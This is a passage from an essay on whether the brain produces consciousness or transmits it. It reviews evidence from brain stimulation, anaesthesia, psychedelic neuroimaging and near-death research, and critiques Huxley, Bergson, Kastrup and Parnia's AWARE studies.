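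The rarity of evoked pain is weaker evidence than it looks. Penfield, working on the exposed surface, could hardly reach the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain. Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, stimulated it in 50 patients. They counted a sensation only if real but not sham current caused it, it recurred on repetition, and it grew with the current. Stimulation caused pain, heat or both at 56 of 342 pairs of electrodes (16 per cent), in 15 patients, mostly in the upper rear part of the insula. These sensations took no more current to evoke than others did. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that activity in the insula rises with how strong a pain feels, and that damage there alters the perception of pain. Pain may well have its own area in the cortex,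 one that is small and hard to reach.

We also can't conclude much from a lack of response when other parts of the cortex are stimulated. Parvizi's group stimulated 93 sites at the front tip of the insula, and at 81 of them patients had nothing to report, yet the same region became active when volunteers had to hold back a mouse click. Devor and Baron could reply that current in the insula travels along nerve fibres, so the pain might arise in whichever area the insula signals to. That is fair, but it also weakens their own argument. If an electrode shows only where a sensation can be started, then the lights people see when the visual cortex is stimulated don't show that seeing happens there, and the contrast between sight and pain no longer supports their view.

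*The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* recalls that Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic and found that patients lost only "certain forms of information", while small injuries to the upper brainstem abolished consciousness. This doesn't show that the brainstem produces consciousness, since unplugging a radio silences it even though the broadcast comes from elsewhere. Koch calls these deep structures "enablers" of consciousness and denies that they provide its contents. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms disputes this in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, asking whether children without a cortex are awake but blank, or whether there is something it is like to be them. As Starr says, we cannot tell from behaviour alone. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem hypothesis as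 distinctly a minority view which the evidence does not definitively exclude, and that seems about right. Even if it were correct, we would still have to ask whether the brainstem produces experience or admits it.

### Anaesthesia and the problem of report

Volunteers given rising doses of a general anaesthetic lose their abilities one at a time, although anaesthesia seems to remove all experience at once. Bitbol takes the sequence from the neurologist Adam Zeman. The volunteers first lose some of their appreciation of pain, but can still hold a conversation and will remember it. At a higher dose they still answer and follow requests but will remember nothing later. At a higher dose again they stop responding, yet events during the anaesthesia can still affect how they react afterwards. Their brain waves slow as the dose rises.

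A patient who says afterwards "I felt nothing" may have felt something and forgotten it. Bitbol mentions patients under another class of anaesthetic who pressed a lever during the procedure, and could even report pain, but remembered none of it. Masi makes the same point with "twilight" sedation, in which patients carry out tasks and later don't remember them.

Some anaesthetists check for experience during surgery by tightening a cuff around one forearm before they give the drug that paralyses the muscles. The cuff keeps the drug out of that hand, and they then ask the patient to squeeze. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023), Richard Lennertz and colleagues reported that 37 of 338 patients, about one in nine, squeezed on command when they were supposed to be unconscious.

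Injured patients can be in a similar position for months. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman who had shown no sign of awareness since a road accident. In a scanner, they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. Her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in a scanner or on recordings of their brain waves. The same tests detected responses in only 38 per cent of the patients who could visibly follow commands. A patient who fails both the bedside and brain tests may therefore still be aware.

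Experts can read the same result in opposite ways. *Can they Feel?* describes a study in which Steven Laureys and colleagues gave strong electrical stimulation to the wrist nerve of 15 unresponsive patients. In every patient the midbrain, the thalamus and the first touch area of the cortex responded, but the activity went no further. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* takes such disconnected activity to mean that the patients are unlikely to be aware of the pain. But the midbrain is the top of the brainstem, so someone who accepted Devor and Baron's theory would have to worry that these patients feel pain.

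Bitbol uses the problem of report to lend credibility to the neuroscientist Semir Zeki's proposal that every region of the brain has a "micro-consciousness", which we hear about only when it connects to the pathways of speech and memory. The clinical findings don't support going that far. The patients who turned out to be aware had all eventually given some sign, such as a squeeze of the hand or a pattern in a scanner, whereas a patch of tissue may never give any. If the lack of any sign could never count as evidence against experience, it couldn't count against experience in stones either. It is more sensible to treat the absence of experience as more likely when more kinds of test fail and when brain activity is weaker and more fragmented.

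Hidden experience under anaesthesia also doesn't favour the transmission theory. An anaesthetised brain is still active, and a production theorist can say that the remaining activity produces the remaining experience. Restoring consciousness doesn't settle the question either. Masi discusses an experiment in which researchers woke macaques from stable anaesthesia by stimulating the central lateral thalamus. He points out that cutting the thalamus's connections would also blind a person, yet nobody concludes that seeing takes place in the thalamus. This is a good reason not to call the thalamus the "seat" of consciousness, but it isn't a reason to think that consciousness comes from outside the brain.

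### The broken-radio objection

Critics of the transmission theory have used its comparison with a radio against it. A dropped radio may crackle, lose a station or go silent, but the damage won't change the newsreader's politics or the ending of a play. Brain damage, however, seems to change the programme itself, which a receiver does not contain. Miller's patients took on new values, and the colour-blind painter lost colour from his dreams as well as his sight.

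This is a strong objection to the view that a finished personality, with its memories and opinions, arrives from elsewhere and the brain merely plays it. A defender of that view might reply that a radio with a damaged dial can drift to another station and play a different but coherent programme. But the patient with dementia has the same spouse, the same job and most of the same memories, and is now rude to all their friends. The theory would need a separate station for every such variation, and each injury would have to tune the brain to the matching one.

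James avoided this difficulty from the start. In his theory, a person's peculiarities come from the brain, so brain damage should change them. Masi similarly separates consciousness from "mind", by which he means thought, memory and intelligence. He says one can hold that memory is in the brain and that phenomenal consciousness is not physical.

This reply works, but it attributes to the brain everything that injury or an electrode can alter: colours, words, values, the feeling of owning one's hand, perhaps even the unity of the self. The outside source then accounts only for the fact that there is any experience at all. That may be a defensible theory, but it is far from Huxley's idea of a universal mind full of knowledge that the brain holds back. Lesion studies also cannot test it, since no lesion that changes *what* someone experiences can show where the existence of experience comes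 from.

In his other comparison, Masi says that a scientist who damaged the units of a microprocessor one by one would struggle to work out what program was running, and he regards that program as the real agent behind the machine's behaviour. This is a useful warning about lesion studies, but it supports his case less well than the first comparison, because a running program is stored in the physical state of the computer's memory and damage to the memory will change it. The programmer is outside the machine, but she does not transmit the program to it while the program runs.

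### Bergson on lost words

Memory is the hardest case for the comparison of the brain to a radio, since we don't expect a radio to store past broadcasts. In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Bergson argued that the brain does not store memories of past events. He thought the body retains only habits acquired by repetition, such as reciting a lesson. Memories of particular moments, in his account, survive on their own, and the brain selects those that are useful for action and turns them into movement or speech. On this view, a lesion destroys the means of recalling a memory but not the memory itself.

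Bergson's main evidence was aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In some patients whose vocabulary shrank gradually, words seemed to disappear in a regular order, with proper names first, then common nouns, and verbs last. Bergson thought this would be odd if the disease was destroying cells that stored the words, since the damage should not follow grammatical categories. He thought the order made sense if patients were losing the ability to recall words. On his account, verbs are easiest to recall because the body can act them out, and proper names are hardest because they are furthest removed from anything the body can do.

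Bergson was partly right. Many people with aphasia can produce a word after hearing its first sound, so they have not lost it. But the order of word loss he relied on is not general. Neurologists have since described patients who lose verbs and keep nouns, often after damage further forward in the brain, which is hard to explain if verbs are always the easiest words to reach. Bergson also didn't consider that a word might depend on a pattern of connections spread over many cells, in which case damage could well affect some types of word before others.

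Experiments on mice have come closer to rewriting a memory. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues genetically marked the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, so that light could reactivate them. They then put the mouse in a second box and gave it mild shocks while shining the light. When they returned it to the first box, where it had never been shocked, it froze in fear. If remembering is access to a past that survives in itself, the mouse had access to an event that never happened.

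Bergson could answer that learned fear is a habit, which he had always placed in the body, and that a mouse's freezing doesn't reveal what it experiences. He could not say this about people who vividly remember events that never happened, as Sjöberg thinks some of Penfield's patients did. A Bergsonian can classify these false memories as imagination, but the person can't tell them from real ones. If the brain can construct convincing memories without any contact with the past, there is much less need for a surviving past to explain true memories. As with James's unseen source, though, probably no experiment could test whether the past survives.

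### Does imagining restore the balance?

Bitbol accepts that stimulating the visual areas V4 and V8 can make someone see colour, and that this is more than a correlation. But he argues that it gives neither the brain nor experience priority, because experience also affects the brain. If you ask someone to imagine a coloured surface, their effort to imagine it changes activity in the same areas.

The two cases differ because a surgeon can act on the brain directly, whereas nobody can act directly on an experience. The surgeon's patient need not have been thinking about colour beforehand. An experimenter who wants a volunteer to imagine red has to speak, and the parts of the brain that handle hearing and language have to respond before V4 does. A production theorist or an identity theorist will say that one part of the brain has acted on another, and nothing in the experiment counts against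 this. To show that the two cases are equivalent, Bitbol would need a change in experience that came before any change in the brain. The case of the painter who could no longer picture colours also suggests that imagining them depends on the tissue it is supposed to influence.

Bitbol weakens his own case a few paragraphs earlier. He cites Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which a brain signal came several hundred milliseconds before people became aware of having decided to move, as a sign that consciousness may have no effect on what the brain does. If so, a voluntary decision to imagine red can't be an example of experience acting on the brain. Bitbol notes the doubts about Libet's method, and it would be reasonable to set those experiments aside, but the imagining example would still fit every theory under discussion. His deeper reason for refusing to put the brain first is that electrodes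 and brains are themselves known only through somebody's experience, and that argument doesn't need the imagining example.

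## Brain imaging under psychedelic drugs

Psychedelic drugs such as mescaline, LSD and psilocybin (which occurs in magic mushrooms) seem to add to experience, whereas brain injuries and anaesthetics mostly take something away from it. People who take psychedelics report brighter colours, patterns that move behind closed eyelids, and a sense that ordinary objects matter enormously. If the brain were less active during these experiences, transmission theorists would have a finding that James lacked, one that the production theory doesn't lead us to expect.

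### Huxley's reducing valve

In May 1953 the novelist Aldous Huxley took 0.4 grams of mescaline while the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond observed. An hour and a half later he was staring at three flowers in a vase. Asked whether this was agreeable, he answered that it was neither agreeable nor disagreeable: "It just is." He lost nearly all interest in distance and time. In *The Doors of Perception*, Huxley (1954) explained the experience with a theory that the philosopher C. D. Broad had taken from Bergson. On this theory, the brain, nerves and sense organs mainly shut things out. Huxley called the wider consciousness behind them "Mind at Large" and the brain a "reducing valve" that lets through only the trickle we need to survive.

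Huxley also believed that mescaline blocks enzymes that regulate the brain's supply of sugar, so that the brain runs short and the valve leaks. If so, experience can grow richer while brain activity falls. James had expected the opposite, since in his theory the barrier drops when the brain is most active and rises in heavy sleep. One version of the transmission theory therefore fits a rise in activity, and another fits a fall. A fall might still be hard for the production theory to explain, but a rise would not have refuted transmission in general.

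Broad proposed the theory in *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy* (1949) because he considered telepathy and precognition proven and wanted an account of the brain that left room for them. He wrote that each person is "potentially capable" of perceiving whatever is happening anywhere, but Huxley left out "potentially" when he quoted this. Broad relied heavily on Samuel Soal's card-guessing experiments and put the odds against their results arising by chance at about 10<sup>35</sup> to 1. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had tampered with his records.

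The first brain scans didn't support Huxley either. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière et al., 2018) reports that early studies of mescaline and psilocybin found that the drugs excited parts of the frontal cortex. One study of psilocybin also found that the whole brain used more sugar, whereas Huxley had supposed that mescaline made it use less.

### The psilocybin experiment of 2012

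Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues (2012), in *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies*, scanned two groups of 15 healthy volunteers who had all taken hallucinogens before. They injected two milligrams of psilocybin over one minute. This is a moderate dose, about as strong as 15 milligrams by mouth, but it takes effect within seconds, so the researchers could scan the brain as the experience began. Each volunteer also had a scan with an injection of salt water.

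The researchers measured blood flow in the first group by magnetically labelling the water in blood on its way to the brain. In the second group, they used the more common functional scan, which detects changes in blood oxygen. Both methods measure brain activity indirectly, inferring it from the extra blood that active brain cells normally draw.

Five minutes after the injection, the first group rated the intensity of the effects at 6.7 out of 10 on average. The researchers found no increase in signal in any region in either group. Blood flow fell in the thalamus and in parts of the cortex that include the posterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex. These two areas belong to the *default mode network*, a set of regions most active when people have no task to do, which many neuroscientists connect with the sense of self. In some volunteers, flow through the posterior cingulate fell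 by as much as 20 per cent.

The volunteers whose blood flow fell most also tended to report the strongest effects. In the anterior cingulate the correlation was −0.55, so the fall accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in reported intensity. This is suggestive, but with only 15 people the true correlation could be much stronger or weaker.

The researchers said the results were consistent with Huxley's reducing valve. Koch, in *This is Your Brain on Drugs*, found it "utterly unclear" why such a brain state should cause the effects people value these drugs for.

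### Kastrup's argument from the scans

The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup, who thinks that mind is the basic reality, used the experiment against physicalism. Kastrup (2016), in *What Neuroimaging of the Psychedelic State Tells Us about the Mind-Body Problem*, grants that physicalists needn't expect the brain's total activity to rise. Much of what the brain does is unconscious, and a drug could quieten an unconscious process that was holding others back. But he thinks physicalists must expect a rise *somewhere*, and he argues for this in three steps:

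1. A richer experience contains more information, because the person can tell apart more qualities, and those qualities change more often.
2. If an experience is nothing more than its neural correlate, the correlate must contain the extra information too.
3. The correlate can do that only by changing state in more places or more often, which is what Kastrup means by activity.

Kastrup considers two ways physicalism might explain these results. The first is that the neural correlates of the experience did become more active, but a larger fall in neighbouring unconscious processes hid the rise from the scanner. Kastrup thinks it would be too much of a coincidence for this to happen everywhere. The second is that the trip is always going on unconsciously and the drug only brings it into awareness. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have given us brains that spend so much effort on unnoticed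 visions. He adds that researchers can tell from a scan that a sleeper is dreaming of something as ordinary as a bronze statue, so they should be able to detect the activity behind a psychedelic vision. He does not claim that any of this refutes physicalism outright.

The argument fails at its third step, as an example with a row of eight lamps shows. If someone tosses a coin every second and flips every lamp on heads, four lamps change each second on average, and the row conveys one bit of information, the result of the toss. If someone instead flips one randomly chosen lamp every second, the row conveys three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one lamp out of eight. Activity has fallen by three quarters, but information has tripled. Kastrup's conclusion would follow only if every change in brain activity already conveyed as much information as possible.

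In *Restructuring consciousness* (2015), the pharmacologist Andrew Gallimore uses integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's present state limits its possible past and future states. On that theory, a cell that falls silent can be just as informative as one that fires.

It is also unclear how much richer the experience was. Kastrup cites a study in which 67 per cent of participants ranked a psilocybin session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. But an experience can be significant without containing much information, just as a four-word message can tell someone that a parent has died. For Huxley, colours became more intense while space, time and the will to do anything faded. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* (Swanson, 2018), a review, reports that people on these drugs also do worse on tests of working memory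 and attention. Still, many people see elaborate scenes that they would not otherwise see, and a production theorist should expect something in the brain to correspond to them.

Some imaging studies have found increased brain activity under psychedelics. Beneš, Páleníček and Horáček (2025), in *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, cite a study of ayahuasca, a South American brew that contains the psychedelic DMT. When people who had drunk it imagined scenes with their eyes shut, their primary visual cortex became as active as it did when they looked with their eyes open. Carhart-Harris's team later found that LSD increased blood flow in the visual cortex. These results contradict Kastrup's claim, in *Brain noise doesn't explain consciousness*, that psychedelics increase activity "nowhere in the brain beyond measurement error".

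The comparison with dreams is also weaker than it looks because the studies differed in both the state of the brain and what they measured. The dream researchers looked for small changes in a sleeping brain by recognising patterns of activity across the visual areas, which they had already recorded while the same people looked at pictures. The psilocybin volunteers were awake, so their brains were already busy before they received the drug, and the researchers compared overall levels of activity. A pattern can change completely while the overall level stays the same or drops.

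### Why "less activity" is ambiguous

In 2018 Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly put the argument to a wider public in Scientific American's *Misreporting and Confirmation Bias in Psychedelic Research*, calling reduced activity the most prominent effect of psychedelics on the brain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, Carhart-Harris and four colleagues replied in the same magazine with *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, writing that the early reports of reduced blood flow had not held up well. They cited the LSD study by Carhart-Harris's own team, which found only modest increases, all in the visual cortex.

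That was fair for LSD but too dismissive for psilocybin. In *Two dose investigation of the 5-HT-agonist psilocybin*, a trial with 58 volunteers, Lewis, Preller and colleagues (2017) had already found reduced blood flow across all four lobes of the cortex. They also showed how much the result depends on the calculation. *Absolute* flow is the amount of blood that reaches a region, while *relative* flow is that amount compared with the brain's average. If the average falls from 50 units to 45 while one frontal region falls from 60 to 57, the region's absolute flow drops by 5 per cent, but its relative flow rises from 1.20 times the average to 1.27 times. Lewis and colleagues could therefore support the newer finding of reduced flow with absolute values, or the older finding of a more active frontal cortex with relative ones.

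In *Acute psilocybin and ketanserin effects on cerebral blood flow*, Larsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) measured a fall in blood flow of about 11.6 per cent at the peak of psilocybin's effect in 28 people. The drug also reduced the diameter of the internal carotid artery, one of the main vessels that supply the brain, by 10.5 per cent, which cuts its cross-section by about a fifth. Some of the fall in blood flow may therefore come from the narrower artery and not from a change in brain cell activity. Carhart-Harris's team had checked for a problem of this kind in 2012 by asking volunteers to hold their breath, which widens the brain's blood vessels, and found the same response with psilocybin as with salt water. But vessels inside the brain may still widen normally when a large artery that supplies them has narrowed. An artery can also narrow because the brain is drawing less blood, so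 Larsen's result doesn't rule out a drop in brain cell activity.

Magnetoencephalography avoids the problem of measuring brain activity through blood vessels, because it records the magnetic fields that brain cells create. The review *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* reports that researchers used it on 15 men after an injection of psilocybin. Rhythms of 1 to 50 cycles a second lost power in the association cortex at the back of the brain, as did rhythms of 8 to 100 cycles a second in the association cortex at the front. Kastrup treats this as the most direct evidence of reduced activity.

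But rhythms have power only when many cells act in step. Suppose each of 10,000 cells contributes a wave of size 1. In step, the waves add up to a wave of size 10,000. With random timing they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100 (the square root of 10,000). Power is the square of size, so it drops by a factor of roughly 10,000 even though each cell's wave is the same size as before. The researchers' model of their recordings linked the loss of rhythm in the posterior cingulate to cells that had become *more* excitable. Gallimore explains that these cells lie deep in the cortex and mainly inhibit other cells, so exciting them can lower activity overall.

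Desynchronised cells also produce signals that are harder to predict. Seth's group measured this with an algorithm of the kind used to compress files. The more varied a signal is, the less it compresses and the higher it scores. Scores rose with psilocybin, LSD and ketamine, an anaesthetic with psychedelic effects at low doses. Earlier studies had found that scores fall in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. Kastrup and Kelly object that the rises were tiny next to those falls. Seth and colleagues reply that the studies used different kinds of recording, which makes the sizes hard to compare.

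Kastrup's better objection is that an untuned television would score very high on such a measure, yet a psychedelic experience is nothing like static. He is right that variety alone can't make a brain state an experience or make an experience meaningful, and Seth's group doesn't claim that it can. They suggest that a brain with a larger range of states can support unusual experiences, such as a blending of the senses. This answers Kastrup's challenge to find something in the brain that increases, but it makes no progress on the hard problem.

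In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues published *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* in the journal *Nature*. They scanned seven people before, during and after a 25-milligram dose of psilocybin, and compared the effects with those of methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. They measured *functional connectivity*, which is how closely the signals from different brain regions rise and fall together. Psilocybin changed it more than three times as much as methylphenidate did. Activity became less synchronized within networks, and networks that normally alternate in activity stopped doing so, with the largest changes in the default mode network. The changes were smaller when volunteers did a simple task in the scanner. The sample was small, but scanning each person many times let the researchers separate the drug's effects from ordinary variation.

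Beneš and colleagues reviewed 71 functional imaging studies and described a similar general pattern, in which brain networks become less distinct from one another. However, the studies are not all independent tests. Eleven used the same injected dose as the 2012 experiment, and two of these list volunteers who match that experiment's second group in number, sex and average age. None of the 71 studies used mescaline, the drug Huxley took.

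Even connectivity doesn't always change in the same direction. In one 23-person study in the review, psilocybin raised the connectivity of sensory regions and lowered that of association regions, which combine information from several senses. Simonsson, in *Psychedelics Align Brain Activity with Context*, found the reverse in 62 people scanned while they rested, meditated, listened to music or watched a film. Differences in scanning conditions and signal processing may partly explain the conflicting results.

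| Measure | What it reflects | Main findings with psychedelics |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar use | Energy the brain consumes over an hour or more | Rose with psilocybin |
| Absolute blood flow | Amount of blood that reaches a region | Fell with psilocybin, rose in the visual cortex with LSD |
| Relative blood flow | A region's flow compared with the brain's average | Rose in some regions and fell in others |
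| Power of rhythms | How many cells act in step, and how strongly | Fell |
| Signal diversity | How hard the signal is to compress | Rose |
| Connectivity within networks | How closely regions in one network vary together | Fell |
| Connectivity between networks | How closely different networks vary together | Rose |

The claim that psychedelics reduce brain activity rests on one or two of these rows. The production theory lacks an account of which measure should track the richness of experience, which is a real gap. But these results contradict only production theorists who predicted that blood flow or rhythmic power would rise.

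### Filtering the brain's signals or filtering a wider mind

Neuroscientists still use Huxley's metaphor, but with a different meaning. *The entropic brain* (Carhart-Harris et al., 2014) proposes that the default mode network normally keeps the rest of the brain within a narrow range of states, and that psychedelics loosen its control. Beneš and colleagues describe another theory, in which the thalamus limits how much information reaches the cortex and the drugs weaken that limit. In a third theory, the brain uses its expectations to interpret sensory input, and the drugs reduce the weight it gives them.

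Swanson points out that all these theories share a principle with Huxley's, since each says that psychedelics weaken something that normally constrains the mind. But in Huxley's theory the brain filters a mind that extends beyond it, while in the modern theories it filters its own signals. The sensory information, memory, emotion and imagination that come through when the filter loosens were already in the brain. A production theorist can therefore accept every modern theory of this kind, because none of them requires a mind that extends beyond the brain.

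The ambiguity goes back to the origin of the word "psychedelic". Osmond coined it to mean "mind-manifesting", and Swanson notes that neither Osmond nor Huxley made clear whether the drugs reveal more of a person's mind or more of the world. The drugs might do both even if there is no Mind at Large. Someone whose expectations have loosened might notice a real pattern in a carpet they had walked over for years, and so perceive more of the world through their eyes.

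The imaging studies are relevant to the first kind of filter because they can show which constraints loosen, in what order and with what effect on the person, and they have made some progress on this. They support the second kind only if the extra experience could not have come from the brain, which Kastrup tried to establish. Arora (2025), in *The spiritual core of the hard problem*, cites the reduced activity as a sign that the brain receives consciousness rather than producing it, but treats the findings as contradicting materialism without showing that the brain could not have produced the extra experience.

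Seth and colleagues go too far the other way when they call their research "entirely irrelevant" to whether experience depends wholly on the brain, because some possible results would be relevant. For example, a change in experience with no change in the brain would refute the claim of equivalence that Gomez-Marin and Arnau attack, though identity theorists could reasonably argue for a long time that the instruments had missed a change in the brain. Finding that experience expands when a proposed valve region is switched off would do little to settle the question, because switching off a region that inhibits the brain's own signals would have the same effect.

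A better test would look for information that the brain could not have had. Huxley thought that some people might have extra-sensory perceptions as Mind at Large seeped in. Researchers could have a computer choose one of four pictures and display it in a locked room, then ask volunteers on psilocybin which one it was. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers in 200 trials, and 75 would be about four standard deviations above that. If several laboratories repeated such a result after publishing their methods in advance, and sceptics had ruled out leaks and fraud, the production theory would face a serious problem, because Huxley's theory predicts such a result and the production theory, as it stands, does not. The result still wouldn't prove that the information came from a universal mind, since brains might have some unknown sense.

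## Near-death experiences and lucidity before death

Some people whose hearts have stopped later say they watched their own resuscitation from near the ceiling. If they saw things they couldn't have seen from the bed, they had the kind of information that Huxley's theory predicts and the production theory doesn't. The human brain also goes electrically quiet within about half a minute after blood stops reaching it, so anyone who had a clear experience after that had it without the brain activity that normally goes with experience.

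An experience without brain activity would be stronger evidence against the production theory than any correlation is for it. Injuries, electrodes and drugs all change a working brain, and a transmission theorist can always say that they change what the brain lets through. But if brain activity generates experience, nobody can have an experience without it, so one secure exception would refute the production theory, along with identity theory. Researchers would have to show that the experience happened while the brain was shut down, not just before or after, and that too little activity remained to produce it. Near-death researchers think they are close to showing this, and Koch now appeals to such cases as well.

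In a *near-death experience*, people typically feel deep peace, or seem to enter a tunnel, see a bright light, meet dead relatives or leave their bodies. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) report in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* that 10 to 23 per cent of people who survive a cardiac arrest have such an experience, compared with 15 per cent of patients after a long stay in intensive care and 3 per cent after a brain injury. Very similar experiences follow fainting and narrow escapes in traffic. A flat recording of brain activity is therefore not necessary for these experiences, and the dispute is about whether some people have them while the recording is flat.

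### Hidden pictures in hospitals

Sam Parnia, a specialist in resuscitation, set out to test patients' reports of watching their own resuscitation from the ceiling. For *AWARE—AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014), 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria put up about 1,000 shelves in places where staff were likely to resuscitate people. Each shelf held a picture, such as an animal or a newspaper headline, visible only from above. Each also had a triangle on its underside so that researchers could identify patients who had simply looked up.

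Between 2008 and 2012 the team recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 140 survivors they interviewed, 55 remembered something from the time they were unconscious, but most of them did not describe a near-death experience. Many recalled fear, plants, animals or their families. The researchers defined a near-death experience as a score of 7 or more on a scale by the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson, which has 16 questions worth up to two points each. Nine of the 101 people who completed this stage scored 7 or more, and two of the nine described seeing and hearing their resuscitation.

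Neither of the two patients had been in a room with a shelf. Only 22 per cent of the arrests happened in such rooms, so the chance that both patients would be in rooms without one was about 61 per cent (0.78 × 0.78). The study had therefore not tested any view from the ceiling after four years.

One of the two became too ill for a further interview. The other, a man of 57, recalled an automated voice saying "shock the patient", and then looking down on himself, a nurse and a heavily built man in blue scrubs and a blue hat. His medical records supported the account. Parnia's group estimated from the timing of the defibrillator that he was aware for up to three minutes when they would not have expected his brain to work. But anyone in the room could hear the voice, and Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* quotes the patient as saying that he didn't know whether it "really happened". He also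 saw the man in the hat the next day, so he could have filled in some details then.

In the next study, *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023), staff at 25 hospitals tested patients by bringing a tablet computer and headphones to resuscitations. The tablet showed pictures, and the headphones played words such as "apple", "pear" and "banana".

| | AWARE (2014) | AWARE II (2023) |
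|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 330 | 53 |
| Interviewed | 140 (101 in full) | 28 |
| Remembered something | 55 | 11 |
| Had a near-death experience | 9 | 6 |
| Identified the hidden picture | No test took place | 0 |
| Identified the sounds | Not used | 1 |

The failure to identify the picture is only weak evidence that patients can't see the room from the ceiling, because most of the 28 never claimed they had. One patient's correct identification of the sounds is also weak evidence that people can perceive without a working brain. The words came through headphones, so a patient whose brain was briefly working could have heard them normally.

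The team also attached EEG electrodes, which record brain waves from the scalp, to 85 patients. Resuscitation shakes the patient and disturbs the signal, and only 53 of the recordings were usable. According to Hedrih (2023), in *The brain can exhibit signs of consciousness long after the heart stops*, 47 per cent of the EEG images showed no activity in the cortex, about 5 per cent looked like seizures, and about 41 per cent showed rhythms that the researchers considered normal or nearly normal, sometimes 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. Hedrih also writes that nearly 40 per cent of patients recovered such activity, but MDedge gives this as a share of images, which agrees with the percentages above.

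Parnia's group suggested that these rhythms might be a marker of consciousness. More than half were delta waves, the slowest kind, which are typical of deep sleep and also appear when people lose consciousness as their circulation fails. The faster alpha and beta rhythms of waking life made up only 7 per cent of the images. In their letter *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, Greyson and van Lommel (2024) pointed out that only two of the 28 people interviewed had usable recordings, and neither remembered anything. The study therefore can't connect the rhythms with experience, and it includes no one who had an experience while the EEG was flat.

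### Recordings of dying patients

In 2013 the physiologist Jimo Borjigin and colleagues stopped the hearts of nine rats and recorded a burst of fast, closely coordinated *gamma* waves during the next 30 seconds. They suggested that such bursts could explain why near-death experiences seem more real than ordinary life. Greyson and others replied that the rats' brains were not overactive. Gamma's share of the signal had risen from under 5 to over 50 per cent, but only because the total had collapsed, much as relative blood flow can rise under psilocybin while absolute flow falls. Their objection doesn't apply to the coordination between brain regions, which rose above its waking level.

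Borjigin's group then looked for the same thing in people. *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) describes four patients who had died during EEG monitoring at a Michigan hospital. All were in a coma, and doctors had withdrawn life support with their families' agreement. In two of them, gamma waves surged within seconds of the ventilator's removal, reaching hundreds of times their earlier strength at some electrodes. The waves also became more coordinated where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, an area that some researchers consider a "hot zone" for consciousness.

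This time the absolute amount of gamma had increased. But some of the surge in one patient came from muscles, which also produce fast signals. When the researchers removed the muscle signals, the surge shrank but did not disappear. Both patients had a history of seizures, though the EEG showed none in their last hours. Xu and colleagues accept that the surge may be a side effect of dying with no bearing on experience, since no patient survived to describe what they experienced.

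The timing also makes it harder to explain near-death experiences during cardiac arrest in this way. In both patients, the surge began while the heart was still beating and had sped up. *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* describes an 87-year-old man whose gamma waves grew stronger shortly before his heart stopped. After it stopped, they weakened, though they still made up a high share of the signal. These people died gradually, whereas someone whose heart stops without warning loses consciousness within seconds. The recordings do show that a failing human brain can produce organised activity for a time, which is more than most doctors expected. But nobody has yet recorded a surge in a person who lived to report an experience.

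### A chemical explanation and its critics

Martial's group offers the most detailed account of how a brain in crisis could produce a near-death experience. When the heart stops, the brain runs short of oxygen and glucose, and a buildup of carbon dioxide makes it more acidic. The cells lack energy for the pumps that maintain their electrical charge, so for a while they fire more easily and release large amounts of chemical messengers, which the brain can no longer clear away. In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to between 100 and 200 times its normal level, and dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute.

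The model links different messengers to different features of the experience. Serotonin would bring calm through one kind of receptor and visions through another, the kind psychedelics act on. Dopamine would make everything seem hugely significant, endorphins would relieve pain and bring peace, and noradrenaline would fix the episode in memory. Martial and colleagues think the calm may have evolved from the way some animals play dead when a predator threatens them. They can also cite a placebo-controlled study in which volunteers who took the psychedelic DMT described experiences much like near-death ones.

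The rats couldn't report whether they experienced anything, so the links between their chemistry and human visions are conjecture. The chemical messengers also have no effect unless the receiving cells can still respond, so the experience has to come before those cells fail or after they recover. Martial and colleagues say the timing is still open to debate. They also exclude dualist theories from the start, partly because neuroscientists take it as basic that experience arises from the brain. That is reasonable when building a neurological model, but it means the model can't be evidence that the brain produces experience. At most, the model shows that the production theory can offer an explanation of near-death experiences.

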